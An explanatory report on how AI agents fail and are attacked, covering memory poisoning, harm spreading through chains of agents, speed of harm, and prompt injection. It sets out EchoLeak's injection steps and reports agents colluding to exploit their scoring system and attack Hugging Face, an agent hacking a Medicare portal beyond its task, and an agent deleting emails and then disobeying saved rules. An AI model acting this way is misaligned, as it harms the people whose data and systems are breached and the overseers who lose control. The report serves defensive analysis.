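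The agent has given the worker a correct answer that only the finance manager should have seen. A filter that looks for passwords or account numbers wouldn't catch this. Keeping a separate memory for each user would help, as it would against MINJA, but the agent would lose some of the benefit of shared experience. If the clerk corrected a supplier's address, for example, the agent wouldn't have the correction when it worked for the finance manager. The company could share supplier facts among everyone who handles payments and keep notes about staff and plans separate. It would also have to apply those limits to any other agents that read the same store.

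### Testing an agent whose memory changes

A company usually tests an agent before it has much memory. Suppose the furniture company approves its payments agent in January, when its memory is empty, and by July the memory holds 2,000 notes. The model, instructions and tools may be the same, but the agent now receives stored notes along with the invoices and may choose different actions. Two identical copies of the agent can also behave differently after six months of working with different clerks. A register that lists only the model's version wouldn't show these differences.

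If Yue's explanation is right, longer testing might never have revealed the fault, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

An agent can be more vulnerable to planted text when its memory is otherwise empty. Yang and colleagues repeated some of their tests after giving the agents about 48 sessions of harmless conversation history. The planted text then competed with many other memories, and the agents acted on it less often in all five systems. Letta had previously had the highest rate of later tasks affected, but its rate fell to zero. In Memora, the attacker still got the desired action at least once in 45% of sequences, although only about 5% of later tasks were affected. Testing with an empty memory can therefore exaggerate the danger of planted text and rank memory systems in the wrong order.

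The company could erase the agent's memory every night so that it matches the tested version again, but this would also erase every correction. Suppose the agent misreads the currency on one supplier's monthly invoice. Without memory, it may make the same mistake every month, and a clerk who catches it nine times in ten will still let about one wrong payment through each year. With memory, the clerk may have to correct it only once. The agent that deleted Yue's emails afterwards saved a rule in a file called MEMORY.md that it must show its plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware explains that rules in that file survive compaction. The agent may still disobey them.

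The company can keep most of this benefit by controlling who may write each kind of memory. The clerk and the finance manager could maintain a file of rules that the agent can read but not change. The agent could save its own observations elsewhere, each with its source and an expiry date. Dash and colleagues recommend similar measures, including recording where each entry came from and narrowing the rules on what an agent may save. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models given stronger instructions not to save memories from outside documents still saved what their users directly asked them to. This suggests that a company can make its agent much more reluctant to save information from strangers' emails without making the clerk repeat every correction.

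## Chains of agents: how failures spread and arise between agents

A company can divide a job among several agents. The furniture company might have one agent read invoices and another pay them. The paying agent relies on whatever the reading agent passes on. Even if each agent passes its own tests, the company could still lose money because of how they interact.

### Three ways to arrange agents

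The IMDA describes three simple patterns.

- In a sequential arrangement, agents work one after another, and each agent's output becomes the next agent's input.
- In a supervisor arrangement, one agent coordinates several specialised agents and calls them much as it would call a tool.
- In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other when they need to.

A sequential version of the payments process might have a reader that extracts the details of each invoice, a matcher that compares them with the purchase order, and a payer that releases the money. Alternatively, a supervisor agent could send each invoice to these specialists and decide what to do with their answers. In a swarm, several agents might share the mailbox and pass difficult invoices to one another.

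How agents are arranged affects who can notice a mistake. In a sequential chain, often only the next agent sees it. A supervisor sees every specialist's answer, but if it misunderstands the job, it passes the misunderstanding to all the specialists. In a swarm, a mistake can travel in any direction, which makes it hard to trace.

### Failures that spread

A failure spreads when one agent makes a mistake, or an attacker takes it over, and other agents act on its output. Errors also compound when a single agent works through many steps, but that agent can usually look back at the original material, while the next agent in a chain may receive only a message. Agents have to compress what they know into these messages and lose some of it, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. For example, an agent that reads invoices might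 report "supplier 118, $4,200" without mentioning that the invoice was blurred and the first digit was a guess.

A small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly such losses can add up. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone, and answered the questions from the latest version. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which might look acceptable to someone who checked only one.

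GPT-3.5 is an old model, and asking for a humorous version makes some loss of detail likely. A payments chain would also pass on a few precise fields instead of a whole article. The experiment still gives reason for caution about chains in which agents summarise each other's summaries without returning to the source.

Attacks can spread in the same way. An invoice could contain an instruction that the reader repeats to the matcher, and the matcher to the payer. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which compromised agents automatically forwarded malicious instructions to others. In another study they cite, a single image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to one million agents, and the number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

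### Failures that exist only between agents

Other failures arise even when no agent is faulty. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites research on accidents that arose from interactions among controllers although every component worked as designed. Testing the parts separately wouldn't reveal such a fault, so someone has to test the whole system.

Hammond and colleagues divide these failures into three kinds according to what the agents want and whether their owners want them to cooperate.

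Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. Suppose two payments agents share the mailbox to get through the invoices faster. Both see that a $4,200 invoice is unpaid, and both pay it. Each followed its instructions correctly, and the invoice would have been paid only once if either agent had worked alone.

Hammond and colleagues produced a miscoordination failure with simulated drivers. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in two. The researchers chose conventions that clash, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often agents will disagree in practice. But the experiment shows that training each agent to follow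 its own rules well can make a pair of them worse at coordinating.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach one outcome when another available outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In the IMDA's example, a customer-support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. The support agent could then promise customers refunds that the company doesn't pay. If the two agents agreed on a limit beforehand, the support agent could settle the same complaints without making those promises.

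Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually between agents that should compete. The IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at different companies that observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones, without any instruction to collude. If three timber suppliers used such agents, the furniture company would pay more for wood even though its own agents had done nothing wrong. Researchers have studied this with simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it with agents built on language models.

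These problems are older than language models. Two programs can each pay the same bill, and database engineers prevent this by letting only one program work on a record at a time. Agents make such failures harder to anticipate because they choose their own actions and people may connect agents from different companies without seeing how each one works.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. But they warn that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse, because those failures come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill. For example, more capable pricing agents might reach a collusive price sooner.

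A single incident can also combine a failure that arises from agents' interaction with one that spreads between them. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a small flaw causes planning, retrieval and execution agents to keep revising the plan and handing each other vague tasks. The extra traffic from this interaction strains the system until parts of it fail. Failure then spreads as some agents hallucinate results that others accept as true. One of them selects a malicious tool, and the instructions the tool returns compromise another agent.

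### Drawing the chain as a graph

To see how far a failure could spread, a company can draw its agents as points and connect them with arrows. Narayanan and Nagaraj draw an arrow from one agent to another if the other uses its output or calls it as a tool. The blast radius of a failed agent *v* is then

$$D(v) = \{u : \text{a path of arrows leads from } v \text{ to } u\}.$$

In other words, it contains every agent downstream, however many steps away. Suppose the furniture company divides its payments process among five agents.

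| Agent | Passes its output to | Agents its failure can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, which extracts invoice and bank details | Matcher and records agent | All four others |
| Matcher, which compares invoices with purchase orders | Payer | Payer and reporter |
| Records agent, which updates supplier details | Payer | Payer and reporter |
| Payer, which releases money | Reporter | Reporter |
| Reporter, which writes the clerk's daily list | No other agent | None |

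The reader agent has no access to the bank account, but its mistakes can reach every other agent. The payer's mistakes can reach only the reporter, although the payer can spend up to $5 million. The number of agents a mistake can reach is therefore a poor measure of the money at stake.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a strict rule for using such a graph. If an agent fails its tests, software blocks every agent downstream of it until someone fixes the problem. They tried the rule on a simulated inventory of 17 agents at a financial institution, connected by 15 arrows, and forced the agent that manages trade execution to fail. The rule blocked six others and left ten running. One of the six sends alerts when the institution breaches a limit. The rule blocked it because one of its two sources of information depended on the failed agent, even though the other was sound.

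This result follows from the rule, which blocks everything downstream, and six agents were downstream. Narayanan and Nagaraj used synthetic data and ran no language models, so their simulation can't measure how often a real agent's mistake reaches its neighbours or how much harm it does there. In the payments process, a matcher that caught 90% of the reader's errors would stop most of them before they reached the payer, but the reader's blast radius would stay the same.

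Blocking agents can also remove safeguards. Two of the six blocked agents monitored trading limits or sent alerts about them. The institution would lose both just after its trading agent failed, while it still held the investments it had bought. A person would need to take over the monitoring, or the institution would need a simpler backup.

A supervisor sends instructions to its specialists and receives their answers, which creates a loop between them. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle this by treating each round of work as a new set of agents and limiting the number of rounds. A specialist's mistake in the first round can reach the supervisor and, through it, every specialist in the next round. Almost any failure in a supervisor arrangement can therefore eventually reach every agent.

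The graph's accuracy also depends on the list of connections behind it. In their design, software builds this list from the agents' configuration files, which state what each agent depends on. But some agents create others while they work, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, and no configuration file would list those in advance. Two agents may also affect each other through a shared memory that nobody recorded as a connection. The rule also blocks nothing if the two payments agents both pay the same invoice, because neither has failed a test.

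### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, a research nonprofit, investigated the attack with a contractor from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August.

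OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. According to the investigation figures in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents delegated work to each other to learn how to exploit the automated system that scored their answers, and that the attack became part of that effort.

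A dependency graph based on OpenAI's intended design would have had no arrows between these agents, so the blast radius of each would have contained no other agent. Yet hundreds of them ended up working together. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes them as pursuing goals they couldn't have achieved individually. That makes the incident an interaction failure, and it resembles collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because the agents cooperated when their operator didn't want them to.

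The incident is strong evidence that large groups of agents can coordinate against their operator's wishes, but it doesn't show how often they will, because the circumstances were unusual. Most companies don't run 1,200 agents with hacking skills on tasks the agents can't solve honestly. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security adviser who blamed roughly 200 test tasks that were impossible to complete.

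The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to search the records. They considered manual analysis completely infeasible in the time available. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no specific lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. The number of messages is probably more reliable than interpretations of the agents' motives, such as the claim that some sacrificed their own results for the group.

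### Why systems of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide a larger body of evidence on ordinary tasks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied seven popular programs for running several agents together and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. Six experts examined records of the agents' work to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure. A language model then used the list to label a larger set of 1,642 records.

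The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. Some come from the system's design, such as when an agent disobeys its task specification or repeats completed steps. Others occur between agents, such as when one ignores another's input or doesn't ask for clarification. The rest involve checking the result. Many systems included an agent to verify the work, but Cemri and colleagues found that its checks were often superficial.

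The high failure rates don't measure how much risk the additional agents created, because a single agent can also repeat steps or ignore its instructions, and it would have failed some of the tasks too. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so current systems may fail less often, but the same kinds of failure may persist. Cemri and colleagues improved results by redesigning the systems, and argue that better models alone won't remove all these problems, because even a group of capable people can fail if it is badly organised.

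*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In a sequential chain, later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. In a group whose members criticised each other's answers, the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are individual cases, but they suggest that how a group is arranged can affect which mistakes it makes.

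Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people or organisations and keep their information private. Some of the failures it describes have no equivalent on the earlier list, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. Others become more severe, such as a task's scope getting distorted when one agent hands it to another. The furniture company would face these problems if its payer dealt directly with a supplier's billing agent. After a dispute, the company could read its own agent's records, but probably not the supplier's.

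### Does adding agents multiply errors?

To measure what additional agents contribute, researchers have to compare a group of agents with a single agent under the same conditions. Kim and colleagues did this in 260 configurations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same and varied the models and how the agents were arranged. The six sets of tasks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line work.

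They compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. In the independent arrangement, agents work alone and the system combines their outputs. In the centralised one, a coordinating agent, like the IMDA's supervisor, directs the others. In the decentralised one, agents communicate directly with each other. The hybrid arrangement combines a coordinator with direct communication between agents.

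| Task | Arrangement | Change in performance compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes. If a single agent completed 40% of its tasks, a gain of 80.8% would raise that to about 72%, and a loss of 70% would reduce it to 12%. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a task can be divided. Several agents can examine different parts of a company's finances at once, but each step in planning depends on the one before, so splitting the work breaks up the reasoning.

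The arrangement also affected how far errors spread. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked work before combining it. These factors refer to errors in the records of the agents' steps, not to failed tasks. If a single agent fails half its tasks, no arrangement can more than double that rate. The figures support checking work before combining it, but a company can't predict its losses by multiplying its own error rate by 17.2.

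In Kim and colleagues' study, adding agents tended to make performance worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved since then, so one agent may now be the better choice for more kinds of work. But the fixed computing budget put groups at a disadvantage because their members had to share it. A company willing to pay for more computing might get better results from a group. The patterns are also only tendencies, as the study's statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance, although it predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back to test it.

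In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the average amount of text each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents. With more agents, both the average and the total rose. This finding is about running costs and doesn't show that groups of more than eight make more mistakes.

### The case for more agents

Dividing work among agents can reduce risk as well as add to it. The IMDA notes that a company can give each specialised agent its own limited permissions, and it advises against creating a single "all-powerful" agent with OpenClaw. The furniture company could give only its reading agent access to strangers' emails and only its paying agent access to the bank, so that an attacker who tricked the reading agent couldn't make it pay anyone.

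This works only if the company also limits what the reader can send to the payer. If the payer accepts free text, the reader can pass on the attacker's instructions, and the payer becomes a confused deputy. Ordinary software could restrict the message to a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and the payer could take the bank account from the company's records. The records agent would need similar protection. Otherwise the reader could pass on the false bank details, the records agent could save them, and the $38,000 theft described earlier could still succeed.

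Separating permissions may reduce accuracy, because it divides the process into stages that depend on each other. Groups of agents did worst on similar sequential tasks in Kim and colleagues' study. Giving each agent a share of the invoices would divide the work more naturally, but every agent would then need access to both the mailbox and the bank.

Extra agents can also check each other's work. Suppose three agents handle each invoice in turn, each gets its step right 98% of the time, and any error leads to a wrong payment. Together they get 0.98³, or 94.1%, of payments right, which leaves about 59 errors in 1,000 invoices. If a fourth agent checks the result and catches 80% of the errors, about 12 remain. That is an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 2% for each of the three agents on its own step.

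*The Six Sigma Agent* takes this idea further.

This 2026 paper uses redundancy and consensus, rather than better individual agents, to improve reliability. If three agents each read the same invoice with 98% accuracy and their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong about 0.12% of the time. But if all three made the same mistakes, a majority vote would be wrong 2% of the time, as often as one agent.

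A checking agent that uses the same model as the others may misread the same unusual invoice in the same way too. The next table shows how many wrong payments remain if the checker misses every error in a blind spot it shares with the other agents and catches 80% of the rest. The last column adds a second checker that has the same blind spot but otherwise makes independent mistakes.

| Share of errors in the blind spot | Wrong payments left after one checker | Wrong payments left after two checkers |
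|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| A quarter | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Half | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| All | 5.9% | 5.9% |

When half the errors are in the blind spot, the company gets about 35 wrong payments per 1,000 invoices instead of 12, and a second checker prevents only about five of them. If the company's tests used only false invoices with obvious errors, it could measure a catch rate of 80% and never learn about the errors that every agent misses.

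Using a different company's model for the checker may help, but perhaps less than expected. Hammond and colleagues point out that most agents may end up running on a small number of models, which developers train on overlapping data. A checker that uses different evidence is more likely to find what the others missed. For example, ordinary software can compare each amount with the purchase order, and the clerk can phone a supplier about new bank details, without relying on how a language model reads the invoice.

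## Speed of harm: how much happens before anyone can stop it

The furniture company's average invoice is $2,000, so a single wrong payment that gets past every check is a small loss. The total loss depends on how many more wrong payments the agent makes before someone stops it.

### Rate, number and response time

An agent's rate of action is how many actions it takes per minute, and its number of actions is the total before it stops. A faster agent doesn't always take more actions, because it can run out of work. The furniture company receives about 48 invoices per working day, and an agent that pays 30 a minute finishes them in less than two minutes. If one payment in 500 is wrong, the company still has two wrong payments a month, however fast the agent works.

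Speed matters more when a fault keeps creating new work for the agent. Suppose the payments agent loses its record of what it has paid and pays the same invoices over and over. The number of wrong payments then depends on how fast the agent pays and on the response time, which has three parts.

- Detection lasts from the first harmful action until a person or a program notices that something is wrong.
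- Decision lasts until someone with the authority to stop the agent chooses to do so.
- Shutdown lasts until the harmful actions cease, including any payments the bank is still processing.

A clerk who pays bills by hand sees each payment and may notice a second one to the same supplier. When the agent pays them, the clerk sees only a list at the end of the day, so a second payment could go unnoticed for eight hours. The delay could be longer at night or over a weekend, when the agent can keep working while the clerk is at home.

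### Estimating the loss before stopping

The simplest estimate multiplies these quantities:

$$L = h \times c \times T - R.$$

Here *L* is the loss, *h* is the number of harmful actions per minute, *c* is the loss per action, *T* is the response time in minutes, and *R* is the amount the company recovers. The next table uses invented figures to compare a clerk and an agent, each making only wrong payments until someone stops them.

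| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments per minute | 0.2 (one every five minutes) | 30 |
| Loss per payment | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Response time | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Wrong payments before stopping | 4 | 600 |
| Loss before any recovery | $8,000 | $1.2 million |

The agent loses 150 times as much, even though it makes the same mistake and the company responds just as quickly. If the bank recovers a quarter of the agent's payments, the loss falls to $900,000. The bank will probably recover a smaller share if the company takes longer to respond, because a thief has more time to move the money.

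The estimate also helps a company decide what to improve. Suppose the company takes 15 of the 20 minutes to detect the problem, three to decide what to do and two to shut the agent down. The agent loses $60,000 a minute, so a switch that stops it instantly would save $120,000. Halving the detection time would save $450,000.

Only harmful actions count towards *h*. If one payment in ten is wrong, the agent makes three wrong payments a minute and loses $120,000 in 20 minutes. Broader tools can also raise *c* by letting each action do more damage.

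### When the estimate fails

A daily spending cap limits how much the agent can lose in a day. With the $200,000 cap suggested earlier, the agent would reach the limit after 100 payments, or three minutes and 20 seconds. A company that needs 20 minutes to respond would lose $200,000 whether the agent made 30 payments a minute or 300. But the cap resets each day, so if the fault began on a Friday and nobody looked until Monday, the agent could spend up to $600,000 over the three days, assuming the bank processes payments at weekends.

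The estimate also fails when one action does all the damage. If the agent deletes the only copy of the supplier records, even a one-second response is too late. The company needs to have a backup or a block on deletion in place beforehand.

Harm that spreads can grow much faster than the formula predicts. Suppose the agent saves one false bank account, other agents copy it, and the number of false records doubles every five minutes. There are 16 false records after 20 minutes and 256 after 40, so doubling the response time multiplies the damage by 16. Under the formula, the damage would only double.

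### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital provides real figures for fast automated harm. Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's securities regulator, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an incomplete software update. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

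Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before 1 August 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran this software but missed the eighth, which still had a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned that feature on, so new orders activated the feature on the eighth server. It had originally stopped once a customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved the code that tracked how much had been filled and never retested the rest, so the server kept sending orders.

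In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders and lost over $460 million, an average of about 89,000 trades and $10 million in losses a minute. It lost the money on billions of dollars of shares it hadn't meant to buy or sell, and its own trades affected their prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

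Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error in the old feature. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

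Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear rule on when to disconnect from the market. Staff looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old feature on those too. They therefore probably spent much of the 45 minutes diagnosing the fault and deciding what to do, after they had seen that something was wrong.

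The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, much smaller than the trading loss, in its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

Knight's software had no language model and made no choices of the kind an agent makes, so the case is not evidence of how often agents will fail. It does show that fast automated harm is older than AI agents. It is better evidence of how slowly people can respond, because professionals who were at their desks watching the positions grow still needed 45 minutes to stop the software.

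An agent would usually act much more slowly, because a language model often needs seconds to choose each step. But an agent that can write and run its own programs can act as fast as ordinary software. An agent's mistakes may also take longer to diagnose, because they can differ from one another. Knight's staff were looking for one repeating fault, while an agent might pay one invoice twice and edit a supplier's record to get another through.

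### Hours of work between human decisions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that attackers used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic has high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

At its peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced a rate of thousands per second, which was probably hundreds of times too high, and corrected it the next day. The correct rate is still far beyond what a person could manage by hand, though well below the almost 1,500 trades per second that Knight's software averaged.

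The agent's rate of successful harmful actions was lower than its rate of requests, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

The division of labour is more informative about response time. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and people reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In another, it worked for two to six hours and they reviewed the results for five to 20 minutes. If longer reviews followed longer periods of work, each minute of review covered about 18 to 30 minutes of the agent's work.

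A legitimate company could supervise its own agent in the same way. If it reviewed the work every four hours, an error made at a random moment would go unnoticed for two hours on average. At two requests per second, the agent would make another 14,400 requests in that time.

Reviewing every action isn't a realistic alternative when an agent works at high speed. If the payments agent made 30 payments a minute and each took 30 seconds to check, the company would need 15 clerks checking constantly. The IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent actions becomes impractical at scale.

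Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It did not say when the campaign began, so its total response time is unknown. These details come from Anthropic itself, which sells both AI for cyber defence and the agent that the attackers used.

### Eight weeks to detect a breach

Even a slow agent can do harm that nobody stops. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI didn't learn of it until August.

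The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was supposed to use published statistics. Instead, it found a way to run commands on the portal and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

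Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time, and it was already 19 June there.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
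| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, which makes little difference. OpenAI began reviewing past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack in July, and found the breach during that review. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the breach.

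Australia's own systems also failed to detect the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why.

A faster off switch wouldn't have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Slowing the agent down would have made little difference either, since even if it had taken ten times as long to copy the files, it would have finished weeks before anyone looked. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the weakness in the portal could have exploited it too.

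Detecting the breach also didn't immediately reveal how bad it was. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

OpenAI apologised for its handling of the breach in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during testing, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. According to Infobae, he said this let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. If the 48 hours run from the access itself, that is about 40 times faster than the 83 days in the Medicare case, though it is a single example and comes from the company.

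Australia plans to make AI companies report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A duty to report immediately would have removed at most 29 of the 83 days, because for the other 54 OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report.

### Can machines stop machines?

One objection is that software can check every action as it happens and stop an agent in milliseconds without waiting for a person, so faster agents might only need faster controls.

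Automatic shutdowns work when harm is easy to recognise. Knight's software turned 212 orders into millions, and the SEC criticised the firm for having no control that compared incoming and outgoing orders. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

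The company could also slow the payments agent down. With a limit of one payment a minute, the agent would still finish a normal day's 48 invoices in 48 minutes. A fault that took 20 minutes to stop would cost $40,000 instead of $1.2 million. The company would give up almost nothing, because its suppliers don't care whether it pays them at 9:02 or 9:40.

Automatic limits are much less effective when each action looks normal. The attackers in the espionage campaign broke their work into tasks that Anthropic says "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The $38,000 theft described earlier involved an approved supplier, a genuine invoice and the right amount, so neither a spending cap nor a limit on speed would have stopped it.

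Slow harm can also add up while staying below every limit. Suppose the payments agent pays one false $2,000 invoice a week and an auditor finds the pattern after a year. By then the company has lost $104,000. It would lose about as much if the agent paid 30 such invoices a minute and software stopped it after 100 seconds.

The company could make its automatic monitor more sensitive, but that would cause more false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of wrong payments and flags 2% of correct ones. If two of 1,000 monthly payments were wrong, it would raise about 22 alarms, only about two of them real. If each alarm stopped the agent, the company would have to restart it about once every working day. The clerk might soon restart it without checking the payment, because of the same fatigue that weakens approvals.

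Sometimes a check outside the agent's work can detect harm sooner. In the $38,000 theft, the real supplier will eventually notice that it hasn't been paid, but it might not complain for 30 days. After each payment, the company's software could send a text message to the supplier's phone number on file that gives the last digits of the account paid. An attentive supplier could then report the theft the same day, perhaps in time for the bank to recover the money.

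## How the dimensions combine

The payments agent's speed can lose the furniture company money only if the agent also has access to the bank. A false note in its memory does no damage until the agent pays someone because of it. These features combine in three ways.

- Some cause a particular harm only when all of them are present.
- Some cause harm separately, and each multiplies the harm the other does.
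- Some add nothing to the first loss but hide it or make it last longer.

How the features combine affects what a company should fix. If a harm needs several features together, removing any one of them prevents it. If the features multiply each other's effects, removing one only makes the loss smaller. If a feature only hides or prolongs the harm, removing it doesn't prevent the first wrong payment.

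### The lethal trifecta

Data theft by prompt injection is the best-known harm that requires several features together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that make it possible.

1. The agent can read private data.
2. The agent reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
3. The agent can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data.

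A model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, so an attacker can give an agent orders by putting them in untrusted content that the agent reads. If the agent can also access private data and communicate externally, the attacker can use it to steal that data.

A single tool can supply all three. Anyone can write to an email inbox, the inbox holds private messages, and the agent can send mail from it. Willison points out that data can also leave through any web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks. A company that tries to prevent theft by blocking these routes has to block all of them, because an attacker needs only one. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route, but they can't do this for a user who connects tools from several sources.

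Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule that an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session. It also widens private data to "sensitive systems or private data" and outside communication to include changing anything. If an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to check them. The payments agent has all three, so it would need one of these safeguards.

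| Property | In the payments agent | How the company could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A. It processes untrustworthy input | It reads emails and invoices from anyone | It accepts messages only from known suppliers |
| B. It can reach sensitive systems or private data | It can use the bank account and supplier records | It runs on a test copy |
| C. It can change things or communicate externally | It edits records and releases payments | The clerk approves each change and payment |

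None of these is an easy fix. Accepting only known suppliers wouldn't have stopped the $38,000 theft, because the thief wrote from a real supplier's hacked account. An agent working on a test copy can't pay any bills. The clerk's approval works only if the clerk checks before approving.

The rule does at least cover that theft. The original trifecta doesn't, because it covers only stolen data, and the thief redirected a payment and took no data. Willison acknowledged this limit in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and welcomed the fact that Meta's rule also covers changes to other systems.

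### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the data moved.

1. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, so the model reads them together.
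3. The model follows the instructions and puts private data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically. A trusted Microsoft service passes the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

The email is the untrusted content, the files are the private data, and the image request sends the data out, all without the employee having to click anything.

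Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but data could leave through the software that displayed its answers. That route would not have appeared in a list of Copilot's tools. Copilot also needed very little autonomy, since it acted only when the employee asked it something. A company that looked for this risk only in highly autonomous agents with powerful tools would have missed it.

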